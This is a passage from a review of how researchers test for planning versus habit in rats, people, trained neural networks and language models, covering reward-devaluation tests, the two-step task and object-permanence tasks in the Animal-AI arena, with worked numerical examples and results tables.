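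After long training, the simulated agent could ignore the devaluation even when everything happened in one room. This is probably because, as harmless lever trials accumulate, a trial that has no lever and ends in illness looks to the agent less and less like part of the old situation. The agent could also refuse free pellets, since that test, like the illness trials, involved no lever. When an animal rejected a food but still worked for it, researchers had previously taken this as evidence against model-based control.

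Garrett and colleagues' simulation shows that persistent pressing does not establish a habit, but they don't show that overtrained rats reason in this way. It should be possible to tell the two explanations apart. Making the illness trials more like the lever trials should reduce pressing if overtrained rats keep pressing because they assign the illness to a different situation, but it should make little difference if a cue triggers the pressing directly.

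Failure can also have more ordinary causes. Watson and colleagues mention that an animal may be confused, never have learned what its action produces, or try out other responses once the food stops coming. An experiment with few animals can also easily miss a real difference. *Kicking the habit*, a 2018 paper on human experiments, repeatedly found that people whose behaviour looked habitual knew about the outcomes, and that this knowledge could have controlled their behaviour. The paper therefore questions whether an earlier test by de Wit and colleagues had identified habits at all.

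Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. Watson and colleagues describe a theory by Miller and colleagues in which habits come from repetition alone, and reward matters only because it makes an animal repeat some actions more than others. Under this theory, choosing by stored values isn't habitual, because the agent is still choosing what it values most. An agent trained to take the key 500 times without reward would have a habit. The agent with a stored value of 6.875 for the key might not, although it too would keep fetching the key after the meal had spoiled.

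If Miller and colleagues are right, failing a devaluation test can't show that an action is a habit, because both agents fail. A researcher would have to vary how often the agent repeats an action independently of how much reward the action earns. Watson and colleagues say the theory still lacks direct experimental support.

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on DreamerV2, MuZero and PlaNet, three agents with a learned model built in. All had trouble adapting their plans when the reward changed in one part of their environment. An agent may have a model and still fail to update it, or fail to use the updated part when it matters.

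### Changed rewards and blocked doors for language models

Momennejad and colleagues turned the human experiments into written puzzles and gave them to eight language models, including GPT-4. In one puzzle, a lobby has two doors, one to room 1 and one to room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which has 50 dollars. The model must say which room to enter from the lobby to make the most money, and the correct answer is room 2.

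The next message to the model describes a change in the rewards or the layout. In the reward change, the chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars. In the route change, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. In the detour, the usual door to the 50 dollars is blocked, but a new room 7 leads to room 8 and from there to room 6. The researchers repeated such tests with larger layouts, and with people or objects in place of rooms. The table gives average scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

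| Change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Reward change that requires a new policy | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Route change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Detour on foot | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Detour with a teleporter | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The three stronger models did about as well after a route change as after an ordinary reward change, so there is no sign of the asymmetry that a successor representation produces. But scores varied widely within each condition, and unlike the people in the original experiment, the models still had the whole description in the prompt when they answered. They could use the original and changed connections together, without relying on a prediction stored earlier.

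These averages are also a poor measure of planning. In the six-room puzzle, a model that guessed between the two original rooms would be right half the time. The reward change and the route change each move the correct answer from room 2 to room 1, so a model that switched rooms whenever it read about a change would get both right. The human experiment included games in which nothing changed, which would expose this strategy. A puzzle could also report a change that doesn't affect the best choice, such as a chest in room 5 that now holds 20 dollars.

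The failures on larger layouts are more informative. Some of these layouts had dense clusters of rooms with few connections between them. The models could list which rooms were directly connected, but when asked for a route they invented doors, took long ways round or went in circles. Asked for the shortest path to a room one cluster away, GPT-4 failed in all 30 attempts at its least random setting and succeeded in at most 10% of attempts at the other settings. Model-based choice requires combining individual steps, which GPT-4 could not do reliably even though it had the steps.

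Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models had no planning ability "out of the box", and that they solved the small puzzles because the text already spelled out every route. Another of their results suggests that this conclusion depended partly on the prompt. When the puzzle offered a shortcut on foot, GPT-4's score rose from 0.56 to 1.00 if the prompt told it to reason step by step. The same kind of instruction didn't help when the puzzle had a teleporter.

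These results describe models from 2023. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the old scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Anyone who repeats the tests should write new puzzles, because Momennejad and colleagues put theirs online and developers may have used them as training data.

### A proposed experiment on a trained agent

The written puzzles could not test for habits, because the models only read about the rooms and had no chance to practise. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not run an experiment closer to the one with rats. They want to know what it would take to learn about a human psychiatric process from an AI agent, and they use compulsive behaviour as their example.

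In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to make the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but they more often kept responding after hearing that an outcome was now worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome. One explanation is that their goal-directed control is weak because they know too little about what their actions produce. The other is that their habits are too strong. Schulz and Scheuber report that de Wit and colleagues see their five failures as support for weak goal-directed control, since the rival account relies on repetition to build up habits.

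In the proposed experiment, an agent learns by reward which response to make to each cue. For example, when a red lamp comes on, the agent presses the left button and receives a blue token worth one point. The experiment uses a token so that the experimenter can change its value while the button still produces it. One copy of the agent gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training.

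The experimenter then makes the token worthless. In the silent version, the agent has a separate phase in which blue tokens earn no points. It should receive these tokens without pressing the button, for the same reason that the rat's lever has to be absent. In the announced version, the experimenter tells the agent that blue tokens are now worthless. In both versions, the agent then sees the red lamp again and gets no feedback on what it does.

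Suppose the agent still presses the left button. The experimenter now asks it which response earns which token, to find out what it knows. The final step is to silence the pathway inside the agent that links the lamp directly to the button press. The two accounts predict different results:

| Account | Effect of training length | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
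| Weak goal-directed control | The agent ignores the devaluation after brief and long training | Poor | The agent still ignores the devaluation |
| Excess habit | The agent ignores the devaluation only after long training | Intact | The agent responds to the devaluation |

Researchers have done something similar to the silencing step in rats. Watson and colleagues report that inactivating one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, made the rats' habitual behaviour goal-directed again. This suggests that the rats still knew what their actions produced, and that the habit had kept them from using that knowledge.

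An agent built on a language model might match the first two columns of the table without having either condition. Its training text contains many descriptions of habits, including the idea that long practice makes an action hard to stop, and the agent could behave the way those texts describe. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two controls for this.

The first is a *told copy*, which is the same model without the reward training. The experimenter describes the training to it in words, for example saying that it has pressed the left button for a blue token ten thousand times, and then gives it the same test. If the told copy also keeps pressing after a long described history but not after a short one, the description is enough to produce the result. If it doesn't, the training probably added something the description did not. But a weak model might also fail because it didn't understand the description,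 so the experimenter first has to check on another task that the copy can use one.

The second control is an independent forecast. The experimenter shows the materials to at least two language models from other developers and asks them to predict the result, once for a person and once for a model. The experimenter decides beforehand how close a prediction has to be to count as a match. If the forecasts get the direction and approximate size of the effect right, the experiment can't distinguish a habit in the agent from a continuation of familiar text, because both would produce the same behavior.

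Schulz and Scheuber tried the forecast on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after reading a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes and their size, so the original result is what one would expect from the text alone. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed had used a told copy or a measured forecast.

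They expect forecasts may also predict the excess-habit pattern in the devaluation experiment, which would leave silencing as the most useful test. The agent reads the same input before and after silencing, so the input can't explain a change in its behaviour.

The experiment could still fail for practical reasons. The predictions apply only to an agent that keeps working for the worthless token, and long training may not produce one. It didn't in de Wit's five attempts with people, or in rats that learned two responses for two foods. The silencing step also requires the experimenter to find a pathway from cue to response that is separate from whatever the agent uses to consider outcomes. A researcher can build a small agent with two such parts, but in a language model the same connections may serve both purposes, leaving no separate habit to switch off.

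## The two-step task, from people to trained networks and language models

A devaluation experiment changes the value of an outcome once, so each animal provides only one informative test. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the *two-step task*, a game in which the values keep drifting, so every choice is a small devaluation test. Researchers have since given the task to animals, trained networks and language models.

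In each trial, Daw and colleagues' 17 participants first chose between two Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to them. Their choice led to one of two coloured screens, A or B, where they chose between two more characters and won either money or nothing. One of the initial characters led to screen A 70% of the time and screen B 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. These odds stayed fixed, but the chance of winning with each of the four final characters drifted between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning throughout the 201 trials.

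Players can't see either screen when they make the first choice, so the state that brings the reward is an unseen goal and the first choice is an instrumental step. But the goal is only one step away, and players reach both screens many times. Daw and colleagues also gave their participants 50 practice trials and told them that each first character led mainly to one screen, but not which one. Doing well at this game requires much less foresight than taking the key on a first visit to the flat.

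### One trial in numbers

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) uses a version of the task with a story that makes it easier to follow. The player chooses to take a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. On arrival, the player trades with one of two aliens and either gets treasure or doesn't.

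Suppose treasure is worth 1, and the better alien gives it 80% of the time on X and 20% of the time on Y. The planets then have values of 0.8 and 0.2. A model-based player combines these values with the odds of reaching each planet:

Ship to X: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Ship to Y: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

A model-free player with long experience would have stored about the same two numbers, because they are the average rewards from taking each ship.

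Suppose the player takes the ship to Y but lands on X and finds treasure there. With a learning rate of 0.5, the model-free player raises its value for the ship to Y from 0.38 to 0.38 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.69. Its value for the ship to X is still 0.62, so it takes the ship to Y again. The model-based player raises its value for planet X from 0.8 to 0.9. The ship to X is now worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the ship to Y is worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. This player switches to the ship to X because that ship is more likely to reach the planet where it found treasure.

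Real players don't always choose the option they value most. We can allow for this with the choice rule from Lind's simulations, which here gives each ship a weight of e^(5 × value). The table shows how likely the player is to take the ship to Y again after each possible result.

| After taking the ship to Y | Model-free player repeats | Model-based player repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Reached Y (common), treasure | 59% | 40% |
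| Reached Y (common), nothing | 10% | 20% |
| Strayed to X (rare), treasure | 59% | 20% |
| Strayed to X (rare), nothing | 10% | 40% |

Only the treasure affects whether the model-free player repeats a choice. For the model-based player, treasure makes repeating more likely after a common trip and less likely after a rare one. This *interaction* between reward and transition type is the standard measure of model-based choice. In its simplest form, it is the effect of reward on repeating after common transitions minus the same effect after rare transitions. It comes to (59 − 10) − (59 − 10) = 0 percentage points for the model-free player and (40 − 20) − (20 − 40) = 40 points for the model-based one.

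### A mixture in people

Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their participants. Overall, reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the interaction was also clear. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed the reward effect, 10 showed the interaction, and 7 showed both.

To describe such mixtures, Daw and colleagues used a *hybrid model* that runs both methods side by side and averages their values for each first choice a:

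Q(a) = w × model-based Q(a) + (1 − w) × model-free Q(a)

The weight w is 1 for a purely model-based player and 0 for a purely model-free one. The researchers estimated w for each person by finding the model settings that best predicted that person's choices. The median was 0.39. In the spaceship example, a player with this weight would take the ship to Y again 51% of the time after finding treasure on Y and 42% of the time after finding it on X. The player would take that ship again 13% of the time after finding nothing on Y and 19% of the time after finding nothing on X. The interaction would be 15 percentage points.

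The weight differs between groups of people. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of alcohol use disorder, reports an average of 0.63. The weight is also meaningful only if the hybrid model is roughly right. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) fitted several models to the choices of 548 people and compared them on a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A simplified hybrid model scored 255.2, barely better than a purely model-free one at 257.9. Formulas found with the help of a language model scored about 221, so people evidently do something in this task that neither standard method captures.

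Daw and colleagues also scanned their participants' brains. They found that a signal in the ventral striatum, which researchers had taken to be a model-free prediction error, also reflected model-based predictions. They suggest that a model-based system might train the stored values. A person could then memorise a planner's recommendations and follow them later without planning again. The interaction would still appear, although the planning had happened before decision time.

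### A habit that looks like planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, examined how far the interaction can be trusted. They first simulated the original task, and a model-based player won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free player on 55.8%. Neither did better than a player who chose at random at the first step and learned only at the second. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning gives no advantage in this task. A player therefore has little reason to plan, and a high score is not evidence that it planned.

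Akam and colleagues then simulated a simpler task in which planning wins more treasure. Each ship strays on 20% of trips, and each planet offers a single action. One planet gives treasure 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap every 50 trials. The model-based player won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free player on 59.4%. But the model-free player now showed an interaction too, even though it ignored where its ship had landed.

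This happened because a player with a strong preference for one ship is usually right about it, and the right ship is more likely to lead to treasure after a common trip, or to nothing after a rare one. These two results therefore come more often from trials on which the player already had a strong preference, which it tends to follow again on the next trial. Akam and colleagues removed the false interaction by adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice had been correct. The model-based player still showed an interaction after this correction, but it was about a third smaller.

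The correction doesn't help against a player that uses a richer summary of the past. Suppose a player treats the result of the last trial as a cue and follows four fixed rules:

| Last result | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Treasure on X | Ship to X |
| Treasure on Y | Ship to Y |
| Nothing on X | Ship to Y |
| Nothing on Y | Ship to X |

If this player takes the ship to Y, lands on X instead and finds treasure, it takes the ship to X next. If it finds nothing on X, it takes the ship to Y again. It behaves as a planner would, but its rules don't include where the ships go. Its interaction is (100 − 0) − (0 − 100) = 200 points, the largest possible.

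Akam and colleagues call this player *reward-as-cue*. To learn the rules by ordinary model-free learning, it only has to store separate values for the two ships after each of the four results. In the simpler task, suppose that before the player finds treasure on X, either planet is equally likely to be the rich one. After the treasure, X is 80% likely to be rich. The ship to X brings treasure with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if X is rich and 0.32 if it is poor. After treasure on X, the ship to X is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.61, and the ship to Y about 0.39. These values stay the same when the planets swap, so the player never has to relearn them. In the simulations, such a player won more often than the ordinary model-free players.

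Its choice depends only on the last trial. Earlier trials also influence a model-based player, though less the further back they are, so an analysis that goes several trials back can distinguish the two.

A *latent-state* player is much harder to distinguish from a planner. It estimates which planet is currently rich and takes the ship it has associated with that planet in the past. Suppose it starts at 50% for X and finds treasure there, which raises the estimate to 80%. It allows a 2% chance that the planets have swapped since, which lowers the estimate to 78.8%. It then takes the ship that usually goes to X, but lands on Y and finds treasure. The new estimate for X is (0.788 × 0.2) ÷ (0.788 × 0.2 + 0.212 × 0.8), or 48%, so Y is now slightly more likely to be rich. On the next trial it favours the ship that usually goes to Y, as a planner might.

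This player won about as often as the model-based one, and the influence of its earlier trials faded in the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both models to 100,000 simulated choices from each player, far more than real experiments usually have. Whether this player has a habit is debatable. Akam and colleagues grant that its estimate is a kind of world model, and compare it to the successor representation. But the player never predicts where a ship will take it, and they regard such prediction as the defining feature of model-based choice.

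### Changing where the choices lead

Akam and colleagues propose changing the transitions as well as the rewards. Suppose the ship labelled X now usually goes to Y, and the ship labelled Y usually goes to X. After treasure on X, the right choice is the ship labelled Y, so all four reward-as-cue rules give the wrong answer. If the routes reverse from time to time, the location of the last treasure no longer indicates which ship to take. A model-based player can update its estimate of where each ship goes and combine it with the planets' values as before.

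*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task of this kind, with occasional unannounced reversals. The simulations in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* included explicitly cued reversals. With a cue, the agent doesn't have to discover the change, so a failure is more likely to come from trouble using the new routes than from trouble noticing them.

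Reversals make the latent-state strategy harder but don't rule it out. Because either planet can be rich and the ships can swap destinations, the player would have to distinguish four situations instead of two and store the right ship for each. That is a lot for a rat to learn, but perhaps not for a network with millions of training trials. A stricter test for a network would use combinations of rewards and routes that never occurred in training.

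Akam and colleagues think people in the original experiment were unlikely to use such strategies, because they played only about 200 trials and the instructions encouraged them to think about the transitions. But they also cite a study in which highly trained people kept their model-based pattern while doing a demanding second task, which would normally weaken it. They suggest that long practice might have replaced planning with a latent-state habit.

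### Automatic responses that follow a model

Another possibility is that model-based computation can become automatic. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,572 people in all. They used a different task from Daw's. In the design they started from, participants repeatedly chose between two invented social groups. Choosing one group led to one shape and then a gain of 5 points, and choosing the other led to a different shape and then a loss of 5 points. Some participants then saw the shapes alone, with the points reversed, so that the second group now led to gains.

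Earlier researchers had found that participants could choose the newly profitable group when asked, but the Implicit Association Test, a timed test of automatic associations, still showed a preference for the first group. The researchers concluded that automatic evaluations are model-free. Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that participants had instead come to see the first group as kind and the second as hostile. Changing the points without the groups' knowledge would give participants no reason to revise that opinion. Their first experiment supported this explanation. When they redesigned the task to prevent such moral judgments, two measures of automatic evaluation reflected the new connections.

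Melnikoff and Kurdi also reject the common argument that model-based choice must be deliberate because a memory load weakens it. A memory load can also weaken automatic processes, such as the reading that gets in the way in the Stroop task, where people name the colour in which a word is printed. So we can't infer from a quick or effortless choice in the two-step task that the player used stored values. The new experiments also don't show that people planned at the moment of response, since they might have updated the groups' values beforehand.

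### A network with frozen weights

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang and colleagues tested an artificial recurrent network on the two-step task. The network fed its activity back into itself, so it could carry information from one trial to the next. They trained it with a model-free method, which used prediction errors to adjust the strengths of its connections, known as weights. After they froze the weights, the network still adapted its choices to the results of recent trials, and did so in a model-based way.

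The weights were frozen, so the training method could not have produced this adaptation by raising the value of a choice after each reward. The network had to keep track of recent results in its activity.

Akam and colleagues' objection applies strongly here, because they expect latent-state strategies to develop under long training. If the routes stay the same throughout training, a network can learn to track the rich planet and take the matching ship without predicting where the ship will go. Freezing the weights doesn't rule this out, since a latent-state player also follows fixed rules while updating its estimate of which planet is rich. Reversing the routes would make the test harder to pass this way. Researchers can also look inside the network for a prediction of the next state, as others have searched for plans inside model-free game agents.

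### GPT-3 and later language models

Binz and Schulz gave the spaceship version to GPT-3, then a leading language model, in 200 games of 20 rounds each. They set it to always give its most likely answer. GPT-3 became less likely to take the same ship again after finding treasure through a rare transition (χ² = 36.53, P < 0.001). It became more likely to do so after a rare transition that brought nothing, but this effect was much weaker (χ² = 5.17, P = 0.023). Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate model-based approach.

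They repeated the test with the same odds and a story about a musician who travels on a magic carpet to play for genies in the mountains. GPT-3 again tended to switch after a rare transition with a reward (χ² = 20.30, P < 0.001), but the effect after a rare transition without a reward was no longer significant (χ² = 1.08, P = 0.30).

A simpler explanation fits this uneven result at least as well. The options, a spaceship to planet X and a spaceship to planet Y, included the names of their destinations. A language model that tended to name the place where treasure last turned up would switch spaceships after a rare transition led to treasure, without weighing any probabilities. It would have no particular response to finding nothing. Binz and Schulz generated the games with a program, so GPT-3 can't have memorised them, but characters in stories often return to where they found treasure.

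The prompt in *Centaur* (2024), a project to build a model of human choices, avoids this by using arbitrary letters. The player picks option O or N and arrives in state C or S. But the prompt also states that O generally leads to C and N to S, so the language model can read the routes instead of learning them. To test learning, a researcher could leave out that sentence and shuffle the routes for each game.

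*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines what can be inferred when an AI system performs such tasks. It argues that an agent needs at least three components for the two-step task: incremental learning from feedback, a way to evaluate first choices using the transition structure, and a memory that lasts from the first decision to the outcome. The second requirement is too strong if the only evidence is the usual pattern of choices, because the reward-as-cue player produces that pattern without knowing the transitions.

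In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) put 35 language models through seven psychological experiments, including the two-step task. They scaled their measure of model-based choice so that a random player scored 0 and the average person scored 1. GPT-4 scored well above 1, and larger models were generally more model-based than smaller ones. Scores also rose when the prompt asked the model to step back and consider the problem more generally before answering.

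A model can score above the human level without planning better. If the measure is based on the interaction, a reward-as-cue player would beat every human participant. Coda-Forno and colleagues included all of a model's earlier choices in its prompt, which makes this rule easy to apply because the prompt shows the last result. To detect the rule, a researcher would have to check whether results from several rounds back also affect the choice.

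*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested newer systems, mainly small models that return a decision in a single call without writing out any reasoning. Their average rewards in the two-step task ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for choosing at random. Average reward can't show whether the models planned, because in the original task Akam's simulated planner won on only 55.7% of trials, and his model-free player did just as well. To find out, a researcher needs to know what the models chose next after common and rare transitions, preferably in a version of the task where the routes reverse.

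## Hidden rewards in the Animal-AI arena

The two-step task has only a few states, and the player always knows which one it is in. An animal looking for food also has to get around obstacles and keep track of things that move out of sight. Researchers built Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena, to give artificial agents such problems, and adapted many of its tasks from animal experiments.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes the arena as a fenced square 40 units wide, with an agent one unit across. At each step the agent can move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees, do both at once, or do nothing. It sees the arena from its own position, so it can't see behind a wall or behind itself. Green and yellow balls give it reward, while touching a red "death zone" reduces its reward and ends the trial. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, which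 gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

### Nine hundred configurations in ten levels

The Animal-AI Testbed has 300 tasks, each with three variants that differ in details such as the agent's starting position or the size of the reward. Voudouris and colleagues compared the results of several artificial agents and a group of children across the ten levels. The table gives the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) relative to the first level.

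| Level | What the agent faces | Relative odds of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Rewards in an open arena | 1 |
| 2. Preferences | Choices between rewards, for example in a Y-shaped maze | 1.38 |
| 3. Static obstacles | Rewards partly or wholly behind objects | 1.05 |
| 4. Avoidance | Rewards close to things that cost reward | 0.96 |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Rewards in places the agent must infer, or resting out of reach | 0.56 |
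| 6. Generalisation | Earlier tasks with new colours and surfaces | 1.77 |
| 7. Internal modelling | Earlier tasks with periods of darkness | 1.06 |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Rewards that pass behind objects | 0.30 |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choices between different amounts of reward | 0.18 |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Rewards the agent can get only by moving other objects | 0.37 |

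Levels 3 and 4 require detours, in which the agent may have to turn away from a reward to get round a wall or a death zone. An agent can often do this by going round whatever blocks its way, without working out where the detour leads, even though turning away looks like an instrumental step.

In the "lights out" periods of level 7, the agent's view goes completely black, so it has to act on what it remembers or wait for the light to return. For comparison, Voudouris and colleagues included a hand-coded agent with no memory. It headed for any reward in view and, when stuck, moved forwards to the left or right until free. This agent was still competitive at level 7, presumably because the reward was often still in view when the lights came back on. A good score at that level is therefore weak evidence of internal modelling.

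The learning agents have a mixed record. In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition, developers had to finish their agents before seeing the testbed. The two best entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, used customised versions of PPO, a model-free method that adjusts a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Voudouris and colleagues later trained a standard PPO agent and DreamerV3, which learns to predict how its world will change. Each agent trained for 25 million steps on one variant of every task, so a third of the 900 test configurations were already familiar.

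The January 2025 revision of the paper compares each player's odds of passing with those of an agent that moves at random. The odds were 47 times as high for 59 children aged 6 to 10, whose results come from a 2022 study. They were 22 times as high for each of the two competition entries, 6.5 times for DreamerV3 and 6.2 times for the hand-coded agent. PPO's odds were 0.6 times those of the random agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

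DreamerV3 therefore did about as well as a few fixed rules, although it had a learned model and had practised on some of the same tasks. But the hand-coded agent had easier input, because its 45 rays identified each object they hit and gave its distance, whereas DreamerV3 had to interpret a 64×64-pixel image.

Language models that accept images can also control an agent in the arena. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mecattaf and colleagues that used Animal-AI to investigate the physical common sense of such models. To hide a reward from one of these models, a researcher would have to delete earlier images of the reward from the prompt as well as darken the current view.

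### Acting as if the reward still exists

The odds of passing level 8, where rewards move behind objects, were 70% lower than at level 1. The agents may have lost track of rewards they couldn't see, or the level 8 arenas may be harder to move around in. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need pairs of tasks with the same layout, one with the reward hidden and one with it in view.

*Object permanence* is the understanding that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) defines it by behaviour. Under this definition, an agent has object permanence if it acts as though objects still exist when it cannot perceive them.

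Planning toward a hidden object depends on object permanence. If the agent in the flat acted as if the meal stopped existing once the box was closed, it would have no reason to take the key, however good it was at working out consequences. But an agent can have object permanence without planning. If a biscuit rolls under the sofa and the agent goes to the sofa, it has kept track of the biscuit but may not have considered any later step. Gruber's crows had to choose where to take a tool to get food in another compartment, which is much more demanding.

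*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger set of tasks, O-PIAAGETS (Object-Permanence in Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites). It contains more than 12,000 tasks, including close variants that help researchers rule out other explanations for a pass or a failure.

### A reward that rolls away in the dark

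One group of O-PIAAGETS tasks comes from Chiandetti and Vallortigara's 2011 experiments on day-old chicks. At the start of a trial, the agent cannot move and watches a green ball roll away from the centre of the arena. The lights go out while the ball is still equally far from the left and right sides. In the dark, the ball turns left and rolls behind a wall. When the lights return, the ball is out of sight. There is a wall on the left and nothing on the right that could hide it.

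The agent can now move, and it has to go behind the wall to get the reward. It never saw the ball go there, so remembering the ball's last visible position isn't enough. The agent has to conclude that the ball is on the left because nothing on the right could hide it.

Other versions of the task change one part at a time. In the control version, the ball rolls to the same side but stays in view. An agent that fails this version has some other problem, such as poor steering, so its failure with a hidden ball doesn't show a lack of object permanence. In another version, the lights stay on and the agent can watch the ball disappear. Some arenas have a wall on both sides, so the agent has to use the direction the ball was rolling. In others, one wall is too low to hide the ball.

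An agent could still pass many of these tasks by always going behind the largest wall, so researchers combine the chick task with two others. In the *cup task*, a reward drops behind one of three walls of equal width, and the agent has to choose a ramp that leads to it. If it chooses the wrong one, it can't get back out. In the *grid task*, the reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. The control versions have transparent or missing walls, or holes too shallow to hide the reward.

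| Rule the agent follows | Cup task | Grid task | Chick task with darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where the reward was last in view | Passes | Passes | Usually fails |
| Go behind the largest wall | Has to guess | Has no wall to choose | Usually passes |
| Keep track of the hidden reward | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent that passes all three tasks does not follow either of the first two rules all the time, but it might switch between them, going to the largest wall after a period of darkness and to the last visible position otherwise. An agent that has practised on hidden-reward tasks could learn this combination from reward alone.

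### Children, learners and fixed rules

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used all three tasks. The researchers tested 30 children aged 4 to 7 between January and March 2023, and ran random agents, a hand-coded agent, and five versions each of PPO and DreamerV3. The hand-coded agent approached rewards, avoided death zones and went round walls, but could not remember anything it had seen. The researchers required an agent to do better than both the random agents and the hand-coded agent before they counted its results as evidence of object permanence.

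The artificial agents attempted 4,202 tasks, while the children played about 50. Some versions of PPO and DreamerV3 trained only on basic tasks, such as going round a wall or up a ramp to a visible reward. Others also trained on control tasks, and two versions of each agent trained on 300 of the hidden-reward tasks as well. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed with rewards in view (V) and hidden (H).

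| Player | Basic | Cup V | Cup H | Grid V | Grid H | Chick V | Chick H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 99 | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Hand-coded agent | 99 | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Random agents | 34 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| PPO, basic and all control tasks | 37 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| DreamerV3, basic tasks only | 80 | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| DreamerV3, basic and all control tasks | 18 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
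| DreamerV3, basic, 300 control and 300 hidden-reward tasks | 11 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 27 | 25 |

The grid task provides the clearest evidence. The DreamerV3 agent trained on all the control tasks passed 70% of them, about the same as the children. When the holes were deep enough to hide the reward, its score fell to 6%, while the children's hardly changed. The agent could cross the platform and drop into the right hole, so it probably failed because it lost track of the hidden rewards.

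The cup task reveals much less about the learners. They rarely reached the reward even when they could see it, so we can't tell how they would have done if hiding it had been the only difficulty. The task is more informative about the children, who passed 61% of the time. A player who always climbed a ramp but chose it at random would pass a third of the time. The children scored lower when the reward was visible, but that score comes from a single control task, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

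In the chick task, the hand-coded agent, which had no memory, passed 49% of the hidden-reward versions. It probably found many of the rewards by accident as it went round the walls. The two better DreamerV3 agents scored 21% and 25%, far more than the random agents. A researcher who compared them only with chance might wrongly credit them with object permanence.

The agent that scored 25% also did about equally well whether the reward was hidden or visible, as we would expect from an agent with object permanence. But equal scores are informative only if the agent can reliably do the visible version, and this agent passed only 27% of the visible-reward tasks. It had also practised on some hidden-reward tasks beforehand.

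Training on more kinds of task often made the agents worse at the basic ones. DreamerV3 passed 80% of the basic tasks after training on those alone, but no more than 18% after any of the broader training programmes. The PPO and DreamerV3 agents with the longest training, 10 million steps, passed fewer than 2% of all tasks, compared with 9% for the random agents. Because they failed almost every task, their failures with hidden rewards mean very little. The Olympics winner had trained for 70 million steps, so these agents may have had too little training. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and training programmes they used.

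### Working backwards from passes and failures

An agent may have several weaknesses at once, which are hard to separate by comparing two columns of a table. Burden and colleagues developed a statistical method for separating them. They record what each task demands, such as how far away the reward is or how long it stays hidden, and use the pattern of passes and failures to estimate the agent's abilities. They call their description of how demands and abilities combine a *measurement layout*.

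For most demands, the chance of coping depends on the gap between the ability and the demand:

chance of coping = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

Suppose an agent has a memory ability of 2 seconds. It has a 50% chance of coping when the reward is hidden for 2 seconds, a 73% chance when it is hidden for 1 second, and a 12% chance when it is hidden for 4 seconds. The method multiplies the chances of coping with the navigation, vision and object permanence demands, because being good at one doesn't make up for being unable to do another. If those chances are 90%, 90% and 50%, the agent would pass about 41% of such tasks.

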